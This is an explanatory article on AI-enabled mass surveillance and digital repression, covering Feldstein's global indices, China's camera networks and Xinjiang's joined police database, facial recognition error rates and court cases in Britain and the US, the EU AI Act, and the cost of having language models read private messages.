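# AI-enabled mass surveillance and digital authoritarianism

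## Why AI makes watching a population cheaper, and where it is used

AI-enabled mass surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to monitor a whole population, or a large group within it, without first suspecting anyone in particular. Examples include cameras that compare passing faces with police photographs and software that sorts millions of online posts for signs of dissent. Governments of every kind buy such systems and use them in very different ways. Digital repression is a government's use of digital technology to monitor, silence or punish people who challenge it. Digital authoritarianism is rule that relies on digital repression to keep power. A city that scans every number plate to find stolen cars is practising mass surveillance. If the police use the same scans to list who drove to an opposition rally, that is also digital repression.

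Some writers define digital authoritarianism much more broadly. *Promote and Build*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also includes operations against foreign adversaries, exports to like-minded regimes and the conduct of democracies. The narrower definition distinguishes the tools, which almost anyone can buy, from the kind of regime that depends on them.

### What watching costs

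Surveillance involves collecting information, storing it, analysing it and acting on it. For most of the twentieth century, all four steps required people, so a government could watch only as many citizens as its officials could follow, overhear and read about.

East Germany took surveillance by officers and informers about as far as it could go. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had just over 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Agency. The country had 16 million people (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), so there was one employee or informer for roughly every 57 inhabitants. At the same ratio China, with about 1.4 billion people, would need nearly 25 million. An officer also had to read each informer's report and decide whether it mattered.

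Collecting surveillance data became cheap before analyzing it did, mostly without AI. In 2014, Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* compared the costs of the methods American police can use to follow one person. According to the figures that Gizmodo's *It’s Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* took from their paper, a covert car pursuit costs up to $275 an hour, nearly 7,000 times as much as tracking a mobile phone, which can cost as little as four cents an hour. But when collection is cheap, analysis becomes the bottleneck. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy on Responsible Digital Surveillance* (2021) puts the share of security-camera footage that people ever watch at 2 percent. Nobody can know the exact share, but it is plausibly small.

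AI removes most of the limit that staffing puts on surveillance. A city with 1,000 cameras produces 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it would take 3,000 eight-hour shifts if each guard watched one screen. Suppose instead that software scans the video, compares what it detects with a watchlist (the set of people the system is told to look for) or a pattern of "anomalous" behaviour, and raises 200 alerts a day. An officer who spends two minutes on each alert can check them all in less than seven hours. The figure of 200 is hypothetical, and a badly tuned system could raise thousands of false alerts, but the number of staff needed now depends on the number of alerts rather than the hours of video.

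Steven Feldstein's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) argues that ruling by force creates two problems. Repression takes a lot of labour and grows more expensive over time. The police and soldiers who carry it out also become strong enough to turn on the ruler, which political scientists call a principal-agent problem. Software eases both problems because it needs fewer people, and those people have fewer weapons. It may also frighten citizens into silence without any violence, if they believe that a machine reads everything they write. Feldstein also explains why rulers would want this software now. Coups accounted for 48.6 percent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988 but only 13 percent between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and lost elections became the most common causes. The main threat had shifted from the military to the public, against whom cameras and software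 are most useful.

Feldstein's main example, the Chinese region of Xinjiang, fits his argument less neatly than he suggests. Police there run a platform that joins data from cameras, phones and checkpoints. The authorities reportedly budgeted $27 million for security projects in 2015, and over $1 billion for just the first three months of 2017. Feldstein's claim that the same coverage would have cost far more without AI is plausible, but he gives no figure for it. He also reports police stations every few hundred feet in some districts, with tens of thousands of agents. So AI gave a very large security force far more information to act on, but did not replace it.

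The last step, acting on the output, remains the expensive one. In an interview with the United States Institute of Peace, Feldstein said that digital tools can transform repression in states with capable security services, such as China and Russia, but do much less in places like Bangladesh or Uganda, which lack trained people to interpret the output and follow it up. Software has since improved, which weakens his point about interpretation, but states still need people to act on the output.

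### Which kinds of repression AI changes

In *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), Feldstein divides digital repression into five techniques: surveillance, censorship, social manipulation and disinformation, internet shutdowns, and the targeted persecution of people for what they do online. He told E-International Relations in an interview that these techniques overlap but that each has its own tools.

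AI changes surveillance more than other forms of digital repression, because the main limit on surveillance was the work of analyzing data, which AI can now do. Censorship changes the next most, because censors have to read material before deleting it, and language models (AI systems trained on text, which can read, classify and write it) now do that reading. AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce, but a government must still get people to believe it. It affects persecution mainly indirectly, when better surveillance gives prosecutors more names. It hardly changes internet shutdowns, because a government that controls the network operators can already order them to cut the connection.

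### Counting the countries

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was one of the first attempts to count the countries using these systems. Feldstein examined 176 countries and found at least 75 using AI for surveillance. He and a few volunteers searched news stories, company documents, academic articles and other public material on each country, and graded the sources by reliability. They counted a country if they found documented evidence of AI surveillance there, so a country with one modest project counts the same as China.

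Chinese companies supplied 63 of the countries, with Huawei alone in at least 50. American firms, including IBM, Palantir and Cisco, supplied 32, and Japan's NEC supplied 14. About 51 percent of liberal democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* averages three democracy ratings, classing countries that score 8 or more out of 10 as liberal democracies and those below 2.5 as closed autocracies. The gap deserves some suspicion, because a method that counts public documents will find more in countries with a free press and open procurement records. Feldstein also warned that governments hide what they have.

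A sharper critique came from IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry. Its *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* checks Feldstein's sources and lists errors in both directions. The count was too low because the Chinese camera maker Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and sold it in virtually every country. It was also too high in places because some sources described ordinary cameras, including two 2009 case studies from the Swedish maker Axis that involved no AI. The list of key companies for China included Axis, which barely sells there, and left out Megvii, one of the country's big face recognition firms. Feldstein removed the Axis material and a Canadian example that turned out to be a private shopping mall, and he relabelled the smart city projects that had nothing to do with surveillance. He rejected the criticism that his count was too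 low, because he wanted to count government use at scale, such as 1,000 cameras wired to a control room, and not a police department with a handful of smart cameras.

The index deliberately does not separate lawful from abusive use. This is its largest gap, and neither side could repair it. Feldstein thought outsiders could rarely find out what a government does with its system, and he argued that whether abuse follows depends on the quality of government, meaning courts, oversight and past conduct. So the 51 percent figure shows that democracies own the equipment, but not whether they misuse it.

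The newest worldwide count is his own update, Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*.

| | 2019 index | 2022 index |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Smart city or safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | no category | 38 |

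Part of the rise may reflect better searching and the added category. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* reports that 52 of the 97 countries were democracies of some kind. A yes-or-no count is also now of little use, because the growth since then has been in the amount of surveillance within each country. Brazil counts only once, but a monitoring project there had documented 535 face recognition projects by April 2026, covering perhaps 97 million people, according to *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*, a study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS.

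*The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) covers 70 countries with 88 percent of the world's internet users. It was written for the 2023 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly survey by Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates political freedom. In 55 of the countries, people faced legal consequences for what they had said online. At least 47 governments used commentators to covertly steer online discussion, and in at least 16 countries someone had used generative AI to smear opponents or sway debate. Laws in at least 21 countries required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. Cruder methods were also widespread, with a record 41 governments blocking websites outright.

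The latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), records a sixteenth straight yearly decline. Conditions worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8. But Freedom House assessed only 38 countries, having paused its coverage of 34, so these counts are not comparable with those of 2023. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1 percent of internet users live in countries rated "free", a figure that probably isn't comparable with 2023 either.

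Iran had the worst year. Its government killed thousands of protesters in January and imprisoned around 50,000 people. After the American and Israeli attack in February, it cut most of the population off the internet for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown the survey has recorded. Shutdowns depend on AI less than the other techniques do. Bangladesh improved the most, after a mass uprising in 2024 removed Sheikh Hasina, a prime minister with a long record of censorship and surveillance. The United States kept its "free" rating with 73 points out of 100, although Vesteinsson reports extensive federal surveillance of online activists who had organised against immigration raids in Minnesota.

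### China's cameras, and its credit files

China runs the largest camera networks in the world. The Ministry of Public Security began Skynet in 2005 as a system of police cameras on city streets and at junctions and stations, and police forces later added face recognition. Sharp Eyes, named after a Mao-era slogan about the sharp eyes of the masses, followed in 2015. It extends coverage to villages and housing compounds and links cameras that local governments, businesses and residents' committees already own to shared platforms that the police can search. In some pilot villages, residents could watch the feeds on their televisions at home and report what they saw, which gave the police more people to monitor the cameras.

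Estimates of the total number of surveillance cameras are unreliable. *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (Scharre, 2023), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report with a forecast of a billion cameras worldwide within two years. Analysts expected about half of them to be in China. Such totals mix shop cameras with police ones, and they don't show how many feeds are analysed by software.

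China's social credit system is a loose collection of government records and blacklists, much of it about whether companies pay their taxes and follow regulations. It has no national score that an AI calculates for every citizen from everything the person does, though foreign accounts often describe one. The part that affects individuals most is a court list of people who have not obeyed a judgment, usually to pay a debt, and who then cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, mostly with small rewards. The blacklists do punish people, sometimes with little chance of appeal, and officials have occasionally used them against critics. But they work by sharing files between agencies, involve little AI, and are separate from the camera networks.

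### Selling it abroad

Chinese firms sell much of this technology as safe city projects, which package cameras, software and a control room for a city or national police force. Many of the sales are part of the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's Belt and Road programme of loans and construction abroad. Feldstein found that the sales pitch often came with cheap loans in countries including Kenya, Laos and Uganda.

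Chinese safe city programmes are expensive for the countries that buy them. Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia have each spent more than $350 million on them, according to research that CIVICUS cites. Zambia, one of the world's poorer countries, has about 20 million people, so it spent at least $17 per person.

Greitens (2020) found in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* that countries were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance systems if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. Beijing promotes its systems, but mayors and police chiefs also have problems they hope cameras will solve. The cameras often fail to solve them. Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People whom Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's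 Chinese system largely "security theater".

It is harder to establish whether buyers become more repressive. Greitens judged the rigorous evidence on the effects of these platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent", and Feldstein was still quoting that judgment in 2022. Comparing buyers with non-buyers is misleading because governments that already repress their opponents have more reason to buy. Feldstein's research supports this explanation. He told USIP that restrictions on political freedom lead to digital repression, and that leaders' incentives and the capacity of the security forces matter more than Chinese supply. On this view, a safe city project gives a new tool to a government that was already repressive. This is a weaker claim than the one that China is exporting its political system, but the outcome is still bad for the people being watched.

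### Attempts to restrain the trade

In *The Razor’s Edge* (2020), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Kara Frederick set out an early programme for democracies. Her four recommendations, as Nextgov's *Report Outlines How U.S. Could Counter Un-Democratic Uses of Surveillance Technology* (2020) explains, start from the observation that the United States had not yet found its own balance in using surveillance technology. Democracies needed to offer a working model of their own soon, because "the window to get this right is closing". Her follow-up, CNAS's *Democracy by Design* (2020), developed the idea by calling for American leadership on privacy, common standards among allies and norms for technology companies. Little came of it. Five years later Congress had passed no general privacy law, though a group of allied governments did agree in 2023 on a voluntary code of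 conduct for using export controls against human rights abuses.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added Hikvision, its rival Dahua and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu to its Entity List over their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Nobody may export American technology to the foreign organisations on this list without a licence. The listing makes it harder for these companies to buy American chips and software, but it doesn't stop them from selling cameras to countries such as Zambia. Three years later, Hikvision and Dahua still had nearly 40 percent of the world camera market, according to Feldstein, and more than eighty countries used Chinese surveillance technology. Buyers also use suppliers from several countries. Saudi Arabia went to Huawei for safe city systems, to Japan's NEC for face recognition cameras and to Britain's BAE for internet interception.

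CNAS (2020) had expected that a technologically capable China could work around American controls, especially ones that allies did not share, although the think tank wanted to keep controls aimed at human rights abuses. Controls can work against a company that depends on Western suppliers and customers, as Sandvine did. The United States put Sandvine, a Canadian company that had sold Pakistan an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic, on the Entity List in February 2024 over its business in Egypt. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. Hikvision, by contrast, has an enormous home market and a supportive state.

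In 2021 the European Union rewrote its export rules for dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military or security uses. The new rules let governments require a licence for surveillance technology that is on no control list if the buyer may use it for internal repression, and exporters who know of such a purpose must report it. But the rules define this technology as equipment specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunications systems. That definition fits spyware well but generally excludes cameras that police mount in plain view, even when the software behind them picks protesters out of a crowd.

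## Identifying and tracking people with cameras and joined databases

### From a face to an alert

Facial recognition software lets police pick a fugitive or a protester out of a crowd on camera. The software first finds and crops the faces in each frame of video. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, known as a template. Engineers train the network on huge collections of labelled photographs so that pictures of the same person produce more similar templates than pictures of different people. The software scores how similar each new template is to that of every person on the watchlist. If a score passes the decision threshold, an officer receives an alert with both pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

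London's Metropolitan Police delete the images of people whose faces produce no match, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A government that kept every face template with a time and place would have a searchable record of where everyone it scanned had been.

Someone has to decide how high the similarity score must be to count as a match, because the score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured this for NeoFace, the software that London's police use. At a threshold of 0.60, the chance of a false match was one in 6,000, according to the trade publication ID Tech. At 0.62 the test produced a single false positive, and at 0.64 none. At 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly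 more likely than white or Asian people to be wrongly matched. ID Tech concluded that a threshold of 0.64 eliminates the bias, but the test can't establish that, because it produced no false positives at that threshold to compare between groups. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy points out that London's ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, years before this research, used a threshold of 0.55.

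Even a low error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts, because wanted people are rare. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and the face recognition software gives one false alert for every 10,000 faces, or 10 in total. If two wanted people are in the crowd and the software finds both, the police receive 12 alerts, of which 10 are wrong.

London's published false-alert rate is far lower. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025, or about one in 250,000, with the threshold usually set at 0.64. The same crowd would produce 0.4 false alerts on average at that rate, so about one alert in six would be wrong. The published rate leaves out false negatives, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

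An accurate alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. On 29 December 2025, police cameras in central Manchester scanned 34,400 faces and compared them with a watchlist of 8,684 people, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The police recorded ten of the 11 alerts as true and confirmed and one as true but unconfirmed, and they made three arrests.

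It is disputed whether the remaining errors fall disproportionately on Black people. Eight of the ten false alerts in London's 2025 annual report involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the racial makeup of the crowd scanned. If the crowd was 40 percent Black and errors fell at random, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about 1 percent of the time. If it was half Black, the figure would be about 5 percent. The makeup of the watchlist also matters, because a face is more likely to be wrongly matched when the list contains many similar faces.

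Police also search for faces after a crime by comparing a still picture with a large store of photographs. British testing found much higher error rates for these searches. At a low threshold, the Police National Database's search tool had a false positive rate of 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. For Black women it was 9.9 percent. Police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* found that they reversed the decision a month later. Forces had complained about losing leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late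 November 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing.

### Xinjiang's joined database

Face recognition can give the police a name, and a joined database adds where that person goes, whom they know and how they live. The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform from procurement notices that the regional police had posted since August 2016. The organisation then obtained a copy of the app that connects officers to the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the results. Because the researchers had no password and never connected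 to the central servers, they could see what officers had to collect and investigate, but not everything the platform did with the information.

The platform collects data from cameras, some with face recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data from checkpoints and the visitor systems of schools and housing compounds, and details of parcel deliveries and electricity use. Officials enter much of the rest by hand, including a person's height, blood type, bank account and car colour. The platform files all this under the person's identity number. The Intercept (2021) analysed a leaked police database from the regional capital, Ürümqi, which contained millions of text messages, call records and phone contacts. The database also contained evidence that a public health-check programme had supplied biometric data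 to the police.

The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included unofficial imams and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The list also included people who had returned from abroad, had given up their smartphones, seldom used their front door or consumed an abnormal amount of electricity. Officers also had to note whether a person used any of 51 internet tools classed as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Skype and many of the virtual private networks used to get around censorship.

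When a record looks irregular, the platform can send an officer an "investigative mission" through an app. If somebody has stayed abroad "too long", the officer questions that person or their relatives about the trip and records their foreign contacts. If the traveller is present, the officer searches their phone for banned or unusual software. The officer then reports whether the person seems suspicious. Supervisors use the same app to score officers on the tasks they complete. Officials who fall short risk detention themselves, especially if they belong to an ethnic minority.

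The platform also sends warnings to some checkpoints. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, went to a shopping mall in Xinjiang in the summer of 2019. When she scanned her identity card and looked into a camera, an alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. She had left her police precinct, and had forgotten her usual trick of saying she had no card with her and passing as Han, China's majority ethnic group.

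Accounts differ on how much the platform relied on AI to choose suspects. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents about the platform, told ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, that the platform replaced human judgment with machine learning. But the code Human Rights Watch examined consisted largely of simple rules, such as requiring an officer to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. The code is better evidence than a general description of the system, although the central software could have done more than apply such rules. AI mattered most in collecting the data, for example by recognising faces and number plates.

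The leaked documents include a bulletin on one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps, criminally detained 706 and placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not immediately deal with another 5,508, some because officers had not found them. They sent 87 percent of the remaining 18,904 people to camps or criminal detention.

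The problem in Xinjiang differs from London's false alerts, which occur when the software mistakes one person for another. The Xinjiang police may well have identified the right person most of the time, but they treated using a messaging app or taking a long trip as grounds for detention, so they would have detained most of the same people with a more accurate platform.

China's government justifies the system as counter-terrorism, and some of the violence it cites did happen. Rioters in Ürümqi killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities from 2013. The government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014 and that there had been no attacks for three years. It called the leaked documents fabricated and described the camps as vocational training centres. The lack of attacks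 is some evidence for its case, but the government controls information about violence in the region, and its definition of extremism is broad enough to include an "abnormal" beard. Few of the 36 types have any clear connection to terrorism.

Less is known about the platform today. In *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the American research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) describes it as still in use. She writes that the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards a more dispersed system of forced labour. Her best recent evidence is that a vocational school in Xinjiang ordered a surveillance system for about $113,000 in October 2024. The system has 15 face recognition terminals at the canteen and building entrances, and it sends staff an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew.

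Her later work also covers Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment in all four regions and were acquiring AI systems for biometric identification. Procurement records show what the police ordered, but seldom how officers use it.

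### Protesters, unveiled women and checkpoints

Moscow's metro cameras feed a face recognition system called Sfera. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. Used this way, the watchlist covers people the police expect to cause trouble, and they are easy to catch in the metro because most Muscovites can hardly avoid it.

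One such arrest reached the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European judges ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and that using face recognition against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, so the ruling had little practical effect there.

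Iran uses cameras to enforce its rule that women cover their hair. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify unveiled women, and would send them warnings. Two years later, a United Nations fact-finding mission described Nazer, an app through which police and approved members of the public report the number plates of cars carrying unveiled women. The owner receives a text message, and the police can impound the car after repeated reports. The system needs only informers and a vehicle registry. The mission also reported face recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university. Iranian authorities have used camera footage to look for protesters too, but outsiders can rarely tell whether software, an informer or a phone record led to a particular arrest.

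In the occupied West Bank, Israeli soldiers use a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and check them against a military database. Former soldiers told the *Washington Post* in 2021 that units had competed to take the most pictures, and that the app showed a colour indicating whether to detain a person. Red Wolf, which Amnesty International described in *Automated Apartheid* (2023), scans Palestinians at checkpoints in Hebron. Soldiers can turn back anyone the software does not recognise, so a failed match can keep a resident from going home. The Israeli army replied that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit harm to Palestinians' daily routine, and declined to discuss its capabilities.

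### Joined databases in democracies

Sania and colleagues argue that such uses depend on how officials design and run a system as well as on the type of regime. They compared six systems: Xinjiang's platform, Sfera, British face recognition vans, Flock Safety's number plate cameras in the United States, Amsterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to select targets in Gaza. In all six they found features that help authoritarian practices, such as shared government data and human checks that were mostly a formality. For example, analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender selected, although the military says that they verify every target.

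The study looked for harmful features and left the restraints on each system to future work, so finding such features in every system is less surprising than it sounds. It also records that Amsterdam dismantled its software after audits found bias, whereas the Russian and Chinese systems kept growing. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) also classifies technology by how it is used, and covers British and Israeli face recognition in the same chapter.

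Flock's camera network shows how a joined database can form without a central agency. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and many belong to businesses or homeowners' associations. Police must enter a reason when they search the data, but investigators have found entries too vague for an auditor to check. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get around state laws that restrict access.

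Clearview AI, a New York company, built its database by copying photographs from social media and other public websites without asking the people in them. Its software made a template of each face and kept a link to the source. An officer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back similar faces with links, which often lead to a name. By the company's count, the collection grew from about 3 billion images in 2020 to more than 60 billion in 2025. Its customers include thousands of American police agencies and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Almost anyone with a photograph online can be in the database, including people who have never had any contact with the police.

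European regulators have imposed large fines on Clearview, with little visible effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the European Union and says European data protection law does not apply to it. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the penalty because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. A higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back.

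American lawsuits have changed the business more. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies. In 2025, a federal judge approved another settlement, in which Clearview promised the people in the database 23 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. Several state attorneys general considered this a strange remedy for an invasion of privacy, because those people gain if Clearview prospers.

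### How a weak match becomes an arrest

American detectives mostly use face recognition to search for a suspect after a crime. The software typically returns a ranked list of similar faces. It can do so even when the culprit is not in the database, so the top match may be an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after a face recognition search using a poor still from a shop's security video returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had not seen the theft, only the same video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing him with that video was likely to make the same mistake, and her choice was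 not independent evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches. Police often skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi. Most of the known victims are not white, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, but a white grandmother from Tennessee recently spent nearly six months in jail after a wrong match. The true number is probably higher, because defendants often never learn that the police used face recognition. No one has published a reliable count of searches either, so the error rate is unknown.

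### The case for London's cameras, and the courts

London's police have the strongest published case for live face recognition. They credit it with more than 2,100 arrests and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned between the start of 2024 and April 2026. About a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls, and more than 100 were of sex offenders. In Croydon, south London, police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Biometric Update reports one false alert. The force plans to install similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

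That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned. Without the cameras, some of those arrested would have stayed free for a long time, but the police would soon have caught others. The force has not published a comparison that separates the two groups, so the arrest figures overstate the benefit by an unknown amount. They still show that the cameras find people wanted for serious crimes.

British courts have set conditions on facial recognition without banning it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a campaigner whose face South Wales Police had scanned in Cardiff. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not properly assessed the effect on privacy or done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

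The next big challenge came from Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. London's cameras had misidentified Thompson as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, but they did not arrest him.

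In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the judges had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with human rights. The narrow challenge left other significant questions open, and a clear policy can still allow too much scanning. Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament passes a law on it.

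### What the European Union forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases. This is almost exactly Clearview's method. Article 5 also bans social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or character, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated part of life. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

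The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has large exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for national security.

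The EU's AI Act allows searches of recorded footage under looser rules than live identification, classifying them as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, while leaving the bans on scraping, social scoring and live identification in place. In 2025 Hungary's parliament gave the government power to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Critics said this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly police run their searches, because the act counts a search after a short delay as live but one made days later as recorded.

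## Reading and censoring what people write with language models

### Surveillance and spying

Cameras and joined databases mostly record where people go and whom they meet. Governments found it harder to use what people say to each other, because somebody had to listen to it or read it. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the first kind of monitoring surveillance and the second spying. He gives the example of a private detective, who would report where the target went, whom they talked to and what they bought if hired for surveillance, but the conversations themselves if hired to spy. A government that does either to a whole population is practising mass surveillance in the usual, broader sense.

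Phones and payment cards made it cheap to track people years ago, but listening to or reading their conversations remained expensive. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's collection, the agency was asked to justify the programme and could point only to a single $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. Ball, who reported on the leaks for the *Guardian*, thinks the agency was collecting more data than it could analyse. The data may also have contained few plots.

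Language models can do much of the listening and reading that surveillance requires. They can summarise long conversations, sort millions of them by topic and search them by meaning. Schneier expects governments to ask models who has discussed a subject in the past month, or who plans to attend a protest. Because messages can be stored, officials could also search old conversations this way, including those of people nobody was interested in at the time.

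### What reading everyone's messages would cost

Suppose 10 million people each send 50 messages a day. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. If the average message is 20 tokens long, the day's messages total 10 billion tokens. In 2025, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens of input to GPT-4.1 nano, one of its cheapest models. At that price, a model could read all the messages for $1,000 a day. People taking five seconds per message would need about 87,000 eight-hour shifts to read them.

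The model also needs instructions. Sending a 200-token instruction with every message would raise the bill to $11,000, but sending it once per hundred messages would raise the original bill by only a tenth. The government would also pay for the model's answers, for transcribing phone calls, and for rereading earlier messages when a new one is ambiguous. But even a bill of $50,000 a day would be less than 60 cents per human shift replaced.

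Getting hold of messages can be much harder than reading them. Services such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. A government then has to hack the phone, seize it or make a company scan messages on it. Officers also have to check what the language model flags. If the model processed 500 million messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 50,000 false alerts a day. More than 200 officers would need a full shift to spend two minutes on each.

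### What governments have done with Claude

The best evidence that governments already work this way comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In a threat report published in September 2026, it described surveillance operations it had found on its own service between January and July. Some of the people involved used Claude to build surveillance tools, while others used it to read what people had written and pick out targets.

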